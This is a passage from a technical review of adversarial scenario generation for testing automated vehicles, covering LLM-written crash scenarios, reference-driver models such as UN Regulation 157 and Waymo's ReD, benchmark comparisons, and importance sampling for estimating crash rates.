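A search needs a precise objective, and someone has to write a new one for each type of scenario. Language models can help write these objectives from plain-language descriptions. They can also turn an account of a real crash into simulator files.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, started from 109 crash reports held by NHTSA, each with a text and a diagram. A model that accepts both text and images writes the road layout first and then the movements of the vehicles. Such models tend to replace unusual details with familiar ones, so a three-lane approach in the report may become a two-lane approach in the simulator. To counter this, the program scores each possible next word twice, with and without the report:

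adjusted score = 1.7 × score with the report − 0.7 × score without it

Suppose the report describes a two-lane road. With the report, the model gives "two" a score of 2.0 and "four" a score of 2.2, because four-lane roads were common in its training data. Without the report, the scores are 1.0 and 2.5. The adjusted scores are 2.7 for "two" and about 2.0 for "four", so the model now writes the correct number.

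With one language model, 77.5% of the scenarios ran without manual correction, and with another, 82.6% did. When the models couldn't look up the simulator's documentation, these rates fell to 51.4% and 73.4%. A scenario that runs may still be wrong, and even with the adjusted scores, the average error in the number of lanes was 23.9% with the first model.

Zhao and colleagues rated 88.1% of their scenarios as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for an earlier system. This is weak evidence that their tests are better, partly because they designed the rating themselves. The rating calculates time-to-collision by dividing distance by relative speed regardless of direction, so two cars passing safely in opposite lanes also appear to be in danger. They also attributed the increase to a file format that controls the vehicles' movements more directly. There is no accepted measure to use instead.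 *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier reviews agreed on the lack of standard measures of scenario quality.

In AnchorDrive, the user describes a crash, such as a car that cuts in and causes a rear-end collision. A language model drives both cars in a simulated motorway scene, planning ten frames (0.4 seconds) at a time, while a second model checks each plan and sends back faulty ones. The resulting paths follow the description but are jerky, and the other traffic does not react to them. A language model therefore picks up to ten key positions for each car, such as the start of the lane change and the moment before impact, and a diffusion model regenerates the whole scene so that the cars pass close to those positions.

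The two cars collided in 86% of the finished scenes, and 81% of the scenes matched the description. The diffusion stage made the driving smoother and more typical but lowered these figures from 91% and 85%. They don't measure the safety of any driving system, because the language model controlled both the victim and the attacker. In the example Jiang and colleagues gave, it makes the victim hold its speed while the other car cuts in and slows down. A crash also counts as a success whether or not a careful driver could have avoided it.

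In the role-typed method, a language model drafts each requirement and a program checks it for errors, such as a clause that lets the vehicle under test respond to an attack it cannot yet see. The program returns faulty drafts for up to three rounds of repair. Six language models produced 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts (22%), compared with 100 when the same models wrote the loss as program code instead. That advantage may be partly chance, because in the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, it was 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8 to +14.

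The 22% is far below the 71% for cut-ins and braking, where people had written the requirements. Most of the invalid attempts that reached the optimiser involved a rule about staying on the road that could not be satisfied, typically because the draft confined a turning or crossing vehicle to the road of the vehicle under test. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 NHTSA crash types that the data could represent, and those 11 account for 46.9% of American crashes. But four of the 11 had only one valid attempt, so the result suggests that the method can handle a range of crash types without showing that it covers them reliably.

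### How often planners fail when they can react

In the role-typed study, the researchers also ran two neural-network planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, in closed loop on 100 valid scenarios from each of two data sets. The planners replanned ten times a second. They failed in 6% to 18% of the scenarios, depending on the planner and the data set, compared with 0% to 4% of the unedited scenes. Almost all the additional failures were collisions with the attacker in which the planner was at fault.

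These rates are much lower than AdvSim's or AnchorDrive's, but the figures are not comparable. For example, in every valid braking scenario, a vehicle that kept to its original path would have hit the car ahead, so the open-loop collision rate would be 100%. On 64 of these scenarios, Diffusion Planner failed in 8% and Flow Planner in 13%.

The attacks were mild, so the low failure rates do not prove that the planners are good. The program makes the smallest change that creates a threat, and half of the braking scenarios from one data set required no more than 0.5 m/s² of braking, hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. When the researchers required a more severe attack in the same 64 cases, Flow Planner's failure rate rose to 42% and Diffusion Planner's to 11%. In 62 cut-ins where the attacker also braked to a stop, Flow Planner failed in 58%, up from 9%. A failure rate on generated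 scenarios therefore means little without a measure of how severe the attacks were.

Both planners received the exact positions of other road users instead of detecting them with sensors. AdvSim tested the whole chain from lidar data to planned path but did not let the vehicle replan. Neither experiment shows how often a complete driving system, which can both misread a scene and correct itself, would crash in such scenes.

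### Training on the failures

Developers can add generated scenarios to the training data of the system that failed in them. Each scenario needs an example of correct driving for the system to imitate. AdvSim can use the human driver's recorded path as that example, because the altered vehicles never block it.

After such training, P3's collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% in altered scenes not used in training, and from 8.5% to 7.3% in unaltered scenes. When Wang and colleagues instead gave P3 extra training on difficult but unaltered recordings, its collision rate in altered scenes fell to 21.1%, so about three-quarters of the improvement there was possible without training on altered scenes. All of these rates come from the same open-loop test.

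In the role-typed study, researchers retrained Diffusion Planner on several sets of scenarios. They then tested it in closed loop on 616 dangerous scenes from other recording periods or maps, and on 559 unedited versions of those scenes. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

| Scenarios added to the original training data | Dangerous scenes | Unedited scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 5.4 |
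| Unedited scenes | 40.5 | 4.9 |
| Generated attacks | 34.0 | 3.3 |
| Generated attacks, 1.5 s following distance | 26.7 | 1.8 |
| The same, with more severe braking | 24.2 | 1.8 |
| Attacks from hand-set weights, 1.5 s following distance | 21.7 | 1.6 |

The fall from 36.8% to 34.0% is small. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose test scenes partly for their difficulty for the planner without added scenarios. The comparison with unedited scenes avoids this bias and shows a larger improvement, from 40.5% to 34.0%.

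Most of the further gain came from the example of correct driving. When the researchers kept nearly the same attacks but made the example vehicle stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, the failure rate fell by another 7.3 percentage points. The simpler generator with hand-set weights gave even better results with a similar following distance, although it had produced fewer valid scenarios. The retrained planners also drove more cautiously when there was no attack. With the 1.5-second distance and more severe braking, the planner's progress in the unedited scenes fell by about 4 percentage points, measured against the distance the recorded driver covered.

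## Telling avoidable failures from impossible tests

Planners fail more often as attacks become more severe, and an adversary with no limits can make every planner fail every time. In the cut-in example, that adversary would choose a gap of zero, and the impact speed would be 10 m/s whatever the software does.

### The range of gaps that is worth testing

To tell avoidable failures from impossible tests, testers can put a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human driver, in the same scenario. Suppose this driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the driver brakes and by 8.3 metres during braking, so the driver needs a gap of 15.8 metres to avoid a crash. The vehicle under test, with its old software, needs 18.3 metres. Both crash at gaps below 15.8 metres, but between 15.8 and 18.3 metres only the vehicle crashes, so those crashes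 are avoidable failures.

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds a metre to the gap the reference driver needs.

| Reaction time of the reference driver | Gap the driver needs | Gaps at which the old software fails avoidably |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13.3 m | 13.3 to 18.3 m |
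| 0.75 s | 15.8 m | 15.8 to 18.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 18.3 m | none |
| 1.25 s | 20.8 m | none |

Adding a quarter of a second to the reference driver's reaction time therefore removes every avoidable failure from the record, although the vehicle has not changed. If the driver's reaction time is set to 1.25 seconds, the vehicle even looks better than a careful human, because it avoids crashes at distances between 18.3 and 20.8 metres that the reference driver does not.

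Checking only whether the reference driver crashes can also hide a serious fault, such as the new software's failure to brake at gaps below 16 metres. The table compares impact speeds using the 0.75-second reaction time.

| Gap | Reference driver | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m | no crash | 4.0 m/s | no crash |
| 15.9 m | no crash | 5.4 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 15 m | 3.2 m/s | 6.3 m/s | 10 m/s |
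| 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

If testers discard every scenario in which the reference driver crashes, they can detect the faulty rule only at gaps between 15.8 and 16 metres, a range so narrow that a search could easily miss it. A better measure is the vehicle's impact speed minus the reference driver's. At 15 metres the new software scores almost 7 m/s and the old software about 3. At 5 metres both score zero, so the measure filters out impossible scenarios without a cut-off.

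### Possible, plausible and avoidable

Testers usually want a scenario to meet three conditions. The other road users must be physically able to move as the scenario requires, people must plausibly behave that way, and the reference driver must be able to avoid the crash. Researchers often call a scenario "feasible" without saying whether they mean that the attacker could drive its path or that the vehicle under test could avoid the crash.

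Whether a scenario is plausible does not determine whether a vehicle can avoid a crash in it. A car cutting in three metres ahead is physically possible, and plausible on a crowded motorway, but at a closing speed of 10 m/s no vehicle behind it could avoid a crash. A car reversing slowly along the motorway from 300 metres away is also possible, and easy to avoid, but few drivers will ever meet one.

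Physical feasibility is the easiest condition to impose. Engineers limit acceleration and steering, as in AdvSim. They need a model of how people drive to judge whether a scenario is plausible. To judge whether a failure was avoidable, they have to calculate or simulate what another driver would have done in the same scenario.

### How SaFeR limits an attacker

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, built such limits into each move of the attacking vehicle. Their program generates driving much as a language model generates text. Each move, or token, combines one of 63 accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s² with one of 63 turning rates, which gives 3,969 tokens. A neural network trained on recorded traffic estimates how probable each one is, given the map and everyone's movements so far. Twice a second, the program chooses the attacker's next move in two stages:

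1. It keeps only the 20 most probable tokens.
2. From these, it chooses the one that brings the attacker closest to the vehicle under test while still leaving that vehicle a way to avoid a collision. If none of the 20 does, it chooses the one that comes nearest to leaving an escape.

The second stage requires a test of whether an escape exists. Let h be −1 while the two vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 when they are closer. For a situation s, the program needs:

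V(s) = minimum, over all possible ways of driving, of the largest value h will reach

If V is zero or less, the best possible driver can avoid a collision. In the cut-in example, if the vehicle under test can only brake, V is −1 for gaps above about 8.6 metres and 16 for smaller ones.

Nobody can try every way of driving in a real traffic scene, so Cui and colleagues trained a second network to estimate V from 300,000 simulated interactions. The training penalizes overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates, which moves the estimate from the average driving in the data towards the best. The estimate may still be wrong where no driver in the data tried the manoeuvre that would have worked.

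Each scene was tested twice. In the first run, the vehicle under test repeated its recorded path, so a collision showed that the attack was a real threat. In the second, Diffusion Planner drove the vehicle and could react. The table gives results for 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public data set. The last column shows how far the attacker's speeds differ from recorded ones.

| Method | Collisions on the recorded path | Scenes the planner solved | Difference in speeds |
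|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR, 20 tokens | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.16 |
| SaFeR, 10 tokens | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.15 |
| SaFeR, 50 tokens | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.50 |
| SaFeR without the escape test | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.19 |
| ADV-BMT, an earlier method | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.25 |

The escape test seems to work. If both percentages cover the same scenes, at least 62.6% of SaFeR's scenes were both dangerous on the recorded path and solvable by the planner. Without the test, that share was at most 52.7%. The token limit also matters. With 50 tokens instead of 20, the attacker causes few extra collisions but drives much less like the recorded traffic. With 10, it rarely creates any danger, so the planner's 90.1% means little.

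The percentage of scenes a planner solves is a weaker measure of avoidability than Cui and colleagues suggest. They conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions were theoretically unavoidable, but the result shows only that one planner did not avoid them. Likewise, the 13.5% of SaFeR's scenes that the planner failed may be impossible, or they may reveal faults in the planner. Diffusion Planner also drove in a third of the interactions used to train the escape test, which may have given SaFeR an advantage.

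SaFeR's escape test also assumes the best possible driver, with no reaction time, rather than a human one. A cut-in at nine metres therefore passes the test, although the reference driver needs 15.8 metres.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways. Where it sets no specific limit, it requires the system to handle risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Annex 3 contains two models of such a driver, which help decide whether a crash was preventable.

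The first model is a fixed sequence that begins when the centre of the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). A cut-in counts as dangerous if the time-to-collision is below two seconds.

In the cut-in example, the result depends on when the 0.4 seconds begin. If they begin when the merging car enters the lane, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres after that. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres, which is more than the vehicle under test needs, so every crash with the old software would count as unpreventable. If the model driver judges the risk while the merging car is still drifting towards the lane line,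 17 metres are enough, and crashes at gaps between 17 and 18.3 metres count against the vehicle under test. A car that moves sideways slowly gives the model driver more warning, which makes the standard for the vehicle under test stricter.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, rates how dangerous a situation is and can brake gently before the danger becomes acute. Its developers objected that the first kind of model either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a defensive driver anticipates risks.

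*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) compared both models with human drivers in 38 real cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. One model generally braked later than the drivers, all of whom avoided a crash. A test that uses this model as its benchmark can therefore classify crashes as unavoidable when ordinary people would prevent them.

### Waymo's two reference drivers

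Waymo's earlier model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), predicts when a sober driver who is looking at the danger would respond. The response time starts when another road user stops behaving as the driver would expect, and it is shorter when the danger develops quickly. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) used the model to assess Waymo's vehicle in reconstructions of fatal collisions.

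Its successor also chooses the manoeuvre. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, described a simulated driver that repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from the car's apparent size and how fast that size grows. If the growth is too slow for a person to notice, the simulated driver does not detect it either.
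2. It predicts many possible paths for the other car. At first it favours paths that obey the traffic rules, but it gives this up once the other car breaks them.
3. It calculates how badly its current plan fits these predictions and adds the result to a running total. Schumann and colleagues call this quantity surprise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans. It prefers those that avoid or soften a collision, stay in the lane, keep up speed and require little braking or steering.

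The first step explains why people notice a slowing car late when it is far away. For a car of width W at distance d, closing at speed v, the apparent size grows at a rate of about W × v / d², so at twice the distance it grows a quarter as fast.

In one simulated run, the driver follows another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. When the cars start closer, the response time falls to about one second. In the cut-in example, a reference driver who took one second to respond and braked at 6 m/s² would need exactly as much room as the old software, so none of the software's crashes would count as avoidable.

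Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of scenario, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then applied it with the same settings to a third kind, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. The model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of the 26 people tested in each version of this scenario. This is good evidence that the model generalizes, though only to encounters with a single other vehicle that does not react.

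The model also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming car crossed the lane at a medium angle, most participants in a driving simulator collided with it, and the model collided in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, the collision rate fell to 51.6%. With the original model as the reference driver, about 18% of runs avoid the collision, so testers have to decide what avoidance rate would make an autonomous vehicle's crash in this scenario count as avoidable. They also have to decide whether a model that matches typical participants is a strict enough standard for a careful driver.

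### When the developer sets the benchmark

Waymo (2026) calls the new model the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its own vehicles avoid crashes. Four of the *Nature Communications* paper's seven authors work for Waymo, and the other three are at TU Delft, a Dutch university. A developer that assesses its own vehicles has a reason to prefer a lenient benchmark, and leniency would be hard to detect. A slightly higher threshold for surprise would make the reference driver react later, so more of the vehicle's crashes would count as unavoidable.

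The main reply is that outsiders can check the model. The paper was peer reviewed and compares the model with measured human responses, including those from a Canadian experiment that was not used to adjust it. If the model were noticeably slower than people, this comparison would have shown it. Waymo has also released the research code under a licence that permits academic benchmarking.

This answers the suspicion that the published model is much slower than real drivers, but it leaves other questions open. The licence is non-commercial, so a competitor cannot freely use the code to assess its own vehicles. Waymo says the model can also show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict, but the published comparisons with human data cover sudden conflicts and include no pedestrians. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs other visual cues to handle a pedestrian stepping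 into the street, as well as the effects of fog, glare and darkness.

Regulators might not prescribe a single model of the reference driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed amendment to UN guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, without presuming that any one approach is better. A developer could make its choice more credible by reporting avoidable failures under several reference drivers, as in the table of reaction times. Readers could then see whether a conclusion holds only for the slowest of them.

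### Tests in which a safe action only just exists

Testers can calculate what the vehicle's own brakes and acceleration allow, rather than model a human. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CCTest. It tests InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, research systems that use neural networks to turn sensor data into a path or direct control of the car.

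Suppose that the vehicle under test is waiting at a yield sign while another car approaches on the main road at the speed limit. Let T be the time the vehicle needs to clear the crossing at full acceleration. It can go safely only if:

distance of the approaching car ≥ speed limit × T

The vehicle also needs enough room beyond the crossing to stop behind any stationary car there. If either condition fails, the safe action is to wait. CCTest places the other cars at and around these limits, where the vehicle has to switch from waiting to going. For InterFuser to cross safely from rest at a crossing 20 metres wide, the approaching car has to be at least 24 metres away.

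Every test has a safe action, so a crash always counts against the autopilot. Li and colleagues also used the autopilot being tested to drive the approaching car, so that a crash could not be the fault of other software. But they had to measure acceleration and braking by experiment with each autopilot in control. An autopilot that brakes late gets a longer measured stopping distance, and therefore an easier test.

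All four autopilots crashed both when merging and at yield signs. InterFuser pulled out from rest in every run where the approaching car was 5 to 15 metres away and the road beyond the crossing was clear, which put both cars in the crossing at once. Three of the four hardly ever changed lanes, even when they had plenty of room. LMDrive often turned right at a crossing when its route went straight on, and sometimes drove onto the pavement.

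Each autopilot also failed a test in at least one kind of scenario despite passing a harder version of it. InterFuser merged safely in all five runs when a stationary car was 200 metres ahead, but crashed in one of five when the car was 240 metres ahead. Weng and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

### The same autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard publicly ranks autopilots in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each autopilot drives long routes through traffic with staged hazards. Its score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each incident: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. An autopilot that completes a route but hits two cars scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, even if the other drivers caused both crashes.

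Li and colleagues ran the four autopilots on four sets of routes and worked out who caused each crash in ordinary traffic. The crash counts in the table are totals over all the routes.

| Autopilot | Leaderboard scores | Crashes it caused in ordinary traffic | Typical failure in CCTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 56 to 80 | 14 | pulls out in front of priority traffic |
| Transfuser | 49 to 76 | 37 | does not change lanes when it could |
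| MILE | 10 to 66 | 14 | does not change lanes when it could |
| LMDrive | 20 to 42 | 14 | leaves its route or the road |

Transfuser came second on every set of routes although it caused more crashes in ordinary traffic than any other autopilot. LMDrive's crash count makes it look safer than it was, because it completed only about a quarter to a half of the distance on three of the four sets. Other cars caused 25 of the 104 crashes in ordinary traffic, and the Leaderboard penalized the autopilot for those too. The Leaderboard recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, though all three crashed while merging in CCTest. The Leaderboard places ordinary traffic at random, so cars rarely arrive at the most difficult distance.

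CCTest missed other faults. InterFuser and MILE appeared nearly perfect at traffic lights because the light turned yellow just as each test began and they usually had time to cross. Further checks showed that both also drove through lights that were already red. The Leaderboard recorded these violations in ordinary driving, up to 1.7 per kilometre for MILE.

The Leaderboard's staged hazards were also more informative than Li and colleagues allow. They consider crashes with pedestrians who step out hard to avoid entirely, since a simulated pedestrian keeps walking and may walk into the side of the car. But on one set of routes, MILE crashed in 55 of 116 such cases, InterFuser in 4 and Transfuser in 2. This suggests that most of MILE's crashes were avoidable. MILE had a higher top speed than the other two, so driving more slowly might have been enough.

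All four are research systems with top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, so neither set of results provides much evidence about commercial robotaxis. Still, the comparison suggests that testers need both methods, as Li and colleagues conclude.

### What the filters throw away

Drivers sometimes go the wrong way up a motorway, reverse towards an exit they have missed, or fall asleep and drift across three lanes. A filter trained on recorded traffic gives such behaviour a very low probability, partly because the recordings contain so little of it. The filter is therefore least reliable for the behaviour that most often precedes a serious crash.

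SaFeR's limit of 20 tokens applies at every step, so its effect compounds over a drive. If those 20 tokens cover 95% of what drivers do in any half second, and steps are independent, the chance that a real driver stays within the limit for all ten steps of a five-second drive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of ordinary drives would include a move that the attacker may not make. SaFeR's cap of 5 m/s² on braking also rules out an emergency stop on a dry road, which is a plausible move that often leads to an avoidable collision.

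An avoidability filter makes a different mistake when the scenario starts too late. In the cut-in example, the reference driver crashes at a gap of 12 metres, so the filter discards the case. But a driver who had seen slow traffic in the next lane and slowed to 27 m/s would have had a closing speed of 7 m/s and needed a gap of only 9.3 metres to avoid the crash. Perhaps the vehicle under test should have slowed down too, but a test that starts at the moment of merging cannot show whether it would have.

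A human reference may also be too low a standard for a machine. An autonomous vehicle that responded in 0.3 seconds would avoid hitting the car ahead from 11.3 metres away. Its developer would want to know about crashes from distances between 11.3 and 15.8 metres, even if no regulator would blame the vehicle for them.

Testers can avoid most of these losses by labelling scenarios instead of deleting them. The labels record how probable the behaviour is, whether the best possible driver could avoid a collision, and how hard the reference driver would have hit. A regulator can then count only the avoidable failures, while an engineer can search the rest for faults such as the rule that ignores close objects.

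## Turning adversarial tests into a crash rate

A regulator who counts avoidable failures still needs to know how often they would happen on the road. As Zhao and Peng noted, a single worst case cannot show this. Engineers can estimate it from a large set of dangerous tests if they draw the tests at random and know how much more often each scenario occurs in testing than in ordinary traffic.

### Weighting each crash

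Let p(s) again be the probability of scenario s in ordinary traffic, and let c(s) be 1 if the vehicle under test crashes in s and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is:

q = sum over all s of p(s) × c(s)

In ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw scenarios from p and count the crashes. In importance sampling, they draw from a test distribution t, in which dangerous scenarios are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by t(s) leaves the sum unchanged:

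q = sum over all s of t(s) × [p(s) / t(s)] × c(s)

This is an average over scenarios drawn from t, in which each crash counts as p(s) / t(s) instead of 1. After N test runs, the estimate is therefore:

estimated q = (1 / N) × sum of p(s) / t(s) over the runs that crashed

If a scenario occurs 1,000 times as often in the tests as in traffic, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Engineers can also replace c(s) with the loss L(s) and use the same weights to get the expected loss.

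Suppose that one cut-in in 100,000 ends in a crash. To measure this rate with a relative standard error of 10%, engineers need about 10 million ordinary runs, which produce about 100 crashes. Now suppose that 10% of runs crash under the test distribution and that every crash has the same weight, which must then be 0.00001 / 0.1, or 0.0001. The only uncertainty left is in the share of runs that crash. For a share f measured over N runs, the relative standard error is √((1 − f) / (fN)), which is 10% when f is 0.1 and N is 900. Those 900 runs produce about 90 crashes, and multiplying 90 by the weight and dividing by 900 gives the original rate of one in 100,000.

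In practice, the weights are rarely equal. The more they vary, the more runs the estimate needs, because a few heavily weighted crashes can determine the result.

### Failures that the tests never reach

The estimated crash rate will be too low if t(s) is zero for a scenario in which the vehicle crashes, since no run will include that scenario. Suppose that half of the crashes happen when a car cuts in very close, and the other half when a car cuts in further ahead and then brakes hard. The engineer's test distribution contains only merging cars that keep a steady speed. If the vehicle crashes in 10% of the tests and each crash has a weight of 0.00005, the estimate after 900 runs is about 5 crashes per million cut-ins, with a reported standard error of 0.5, while the true rate is 10. After 90,000 runs the estimate is still about 5, although the reported standard error has fallen to 0.05.

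Giving the hard-braking cases a tiny probability makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the study equals the true rate, but a company that runs the study once will still almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. Suppose these cases cause a crash in one test run in 100,000, so that each such crash has a weight of 0.5. In a study of 900 runs, there is a 99% chance that no such crash occurs, and the estimate is again about half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of studies, a single crash raises the estimate to about 560 per million, 56 times the true rate.

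A common safeguard, defensive importance sampling, draws a fixed share of the moves or scenarios from ordinary traffic. If half of the scenarios are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, so the method never needs more than about twice as many runs as ordinary simulation. This limits the harm from a badly chosen test distribution, but a short study can still miss a failure that the distribution leaves out. In the example, only about one study in 440 would have a hard-braking crash among its 450 ordinary runs. A better precaution is to search for different kinds of failure first, then include each of them in the test distribution.

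### The cross-entropy method

The ideal test distribution would contain only crashes, each in proportion to its probability in ordinary traffic. Every run would then crash with a weight of exactly q, so one run would be enough to determine q. Building this distribution would require already knowing q and every scenario that leads to a crash, but it shows that tests should concentrate on the most probable crashes rather than the most violent ones, and should cover every failure path, not just the most likely one.

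The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in rounds:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings, and start with the settings that describe ordinary traffic.
2. Draw a batch of scenarios and run them.
3. Keep the runs that crashed or, if there are too few, the most dangerous 1%.
4. Weight each of these runs by p(s) / t(s), and change the settings so that the distribution fits the weighted runs as closely as possible.
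5. Return to step 2 until the settings stop changing.

For example, let x be 1 divided by the time-to-collision at the moment of merging, so a larger x means more urgency. Suppose x follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per second, and the vehicle crashes whenever x exceeds 1 per second, which means a time-to-collision below one second. The vehicle then crashes in e^(−10) of cut-ins, or about 45 in a million.

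The first 1,000 runs will probably include no crash. The ten most dangerous have values of x above about 0.46 and average about 0.56, so the second round uses a mean of 0.56. About 17% of its runs crash. The weighted average of x in those crashes is about 1.1, which becomes the next mean. With that mean, 40% of runs crash, and about 1,300 runs are enough to measure the crash rate to within 10%, compared with 2.2 million in ordinary simulation.

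The choice of distribution family matters because an exponential distribution can only shift as a whole. If crashes come from two separate regions and the early rounds find only one, each adjustment moves the tests towards that region and away from the other. The method can therefore leave the second region with too few tests, which makes the estimated crash rate too low.

### Lane changes and car-following

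The first large applications came from the University of Michigan. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, started from 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded around Ann Arbor. In about 174,000 of these, the merging car was slower than the car behind. The researchers described each cut-in by the merging car's speed, the gap and the time-to-collision, and used the cross-entropy method to make short gaps and short times-to-collision more common. The simulated vehicle under test had adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo.

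In their car-following study, Zhao and colleagues faced a harder problem, because the leading car chose a new acceleration every 0.3 seconds, up to 119 times in a run. They calculated the most probable series of accelerations that would end in a crash at a given moment, instead of using the cross-entropy method. They then shifted the leading car's random accelerations towards that series, picking a different moment for each run. The calculation requires the equations of the vehicle's controller, so testers would need a stand-in model if the vehicle's software were secret.

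The table shows how much testing each method needed to measure a rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence. A conflict means the vehicle came within 30 feet (9 metres) of the car ahead.

| Event | Ordinary simulation | Accelerated tests | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Lane change, crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
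| Car-following, conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 328 |
| Car-following, crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 |

Part of the saving in the lane-change figures comes from skipping the driving between lane changes, which any simulation can do without importance sampling. A slower car cut in only once every 7.6 miles, and the ordinary total includes all the miles in between. Counted in runs, conflicts took 364 accelerated tests instead of 5,900 ordinary ones, which is 16 times fewer rather than 2,770. The comparison also leaves out at least 1,000 runs used to search for the test distribution. These extra runs matter much less for crashes, where the ordinary total corresponds to about 6 million lane changes.

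The car-following study also shows that making other drivers more aggressive is not enough. When Zhao and colleagues drew the leading car's accelerations evenly from a wide range, the estimate had barely begun to settle after a million runs. A crash required well-timed moves. Typically the leading car sped up, the car behind accelerated to catch up, and the leading car then braked hard while the car behind was still going too fast. Neither the European consumer tests nor the ISO standard tests of the time included this manoeuvre.

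In both studies, the weighted estimates agreed with ordinary simulation. This is good evidence that the method works for a simple controller facing one other car. Zhao and Peng summarized the results more boldly, writing that 1,000 test miles could yield the equivalent of 300,000 to 100 million miles on the road. Those 1,000 miles would provide evidence only about following and cut-ins, not about pedestrians, junctions or snow, which Zhao and Peng listed as work still to be done.

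### A driving system that uses a camera

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a much more complicated test in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The vehicle under test shared a 2-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five other cars. One of the driving systems tested relied mainly on lidar, and another used a neural network that turned rendered camera images and lidar data directly into control commands. The researchers trained neural networks on recorded traffic to drive the other cars. The test distribution covered those cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 numbers inside the network that controlled them.

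The tests produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues also reported a gain of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, but much of that came from running the simulator faster than real time. The gain from sampling is small compared with the Michigan results, partly because O'Kelly's team limited how far the test distribution could move. Without those limits, the weights became numerically unstable, and the other cars might have stopped driving like people.

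They counted a dangerous event whenever the time-to-collision fell below a threshold, even if no crash followed. The table gives their estimates and standard errors for the camera system, in events per 100,000 runs. Each estimate is based on 50,000 runs.

| Time-to-collision below | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 s | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
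| 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 s | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

The importance-sampling estimate is lower in every row. Chance may explain this, because an event below 0.22 seconds also counts in the other three rows. But the same pattern would appear if importance sampling had partly missed a kind of failure. The lidar system allows a better check, because O'Kelly and colleagues tested it in 1.3 million ordinary runs. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, those runs produced 133 events per 100,000, while importance sampling estimated 108, about 2.5 standard errors lower. The paper calls its estimates for the camera system better calibrated because they vary less, but low variation shows only that repeated studies would give similar estimates, which could all be too low.

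The search also took a lot of computation. For the lidar system it took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), five times the 100,000 used for the estimate. Such a search is worthwhile only if engineers can reuse its result, for instance on later versions of the software.

### Changing only a few moves

The crash rate is hard to estimate for long drives with many cars because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every move in it. If each of 20 altered moves multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, the weights range from about one millionth to more than 3,000, so a handful of runs determines the estimate.

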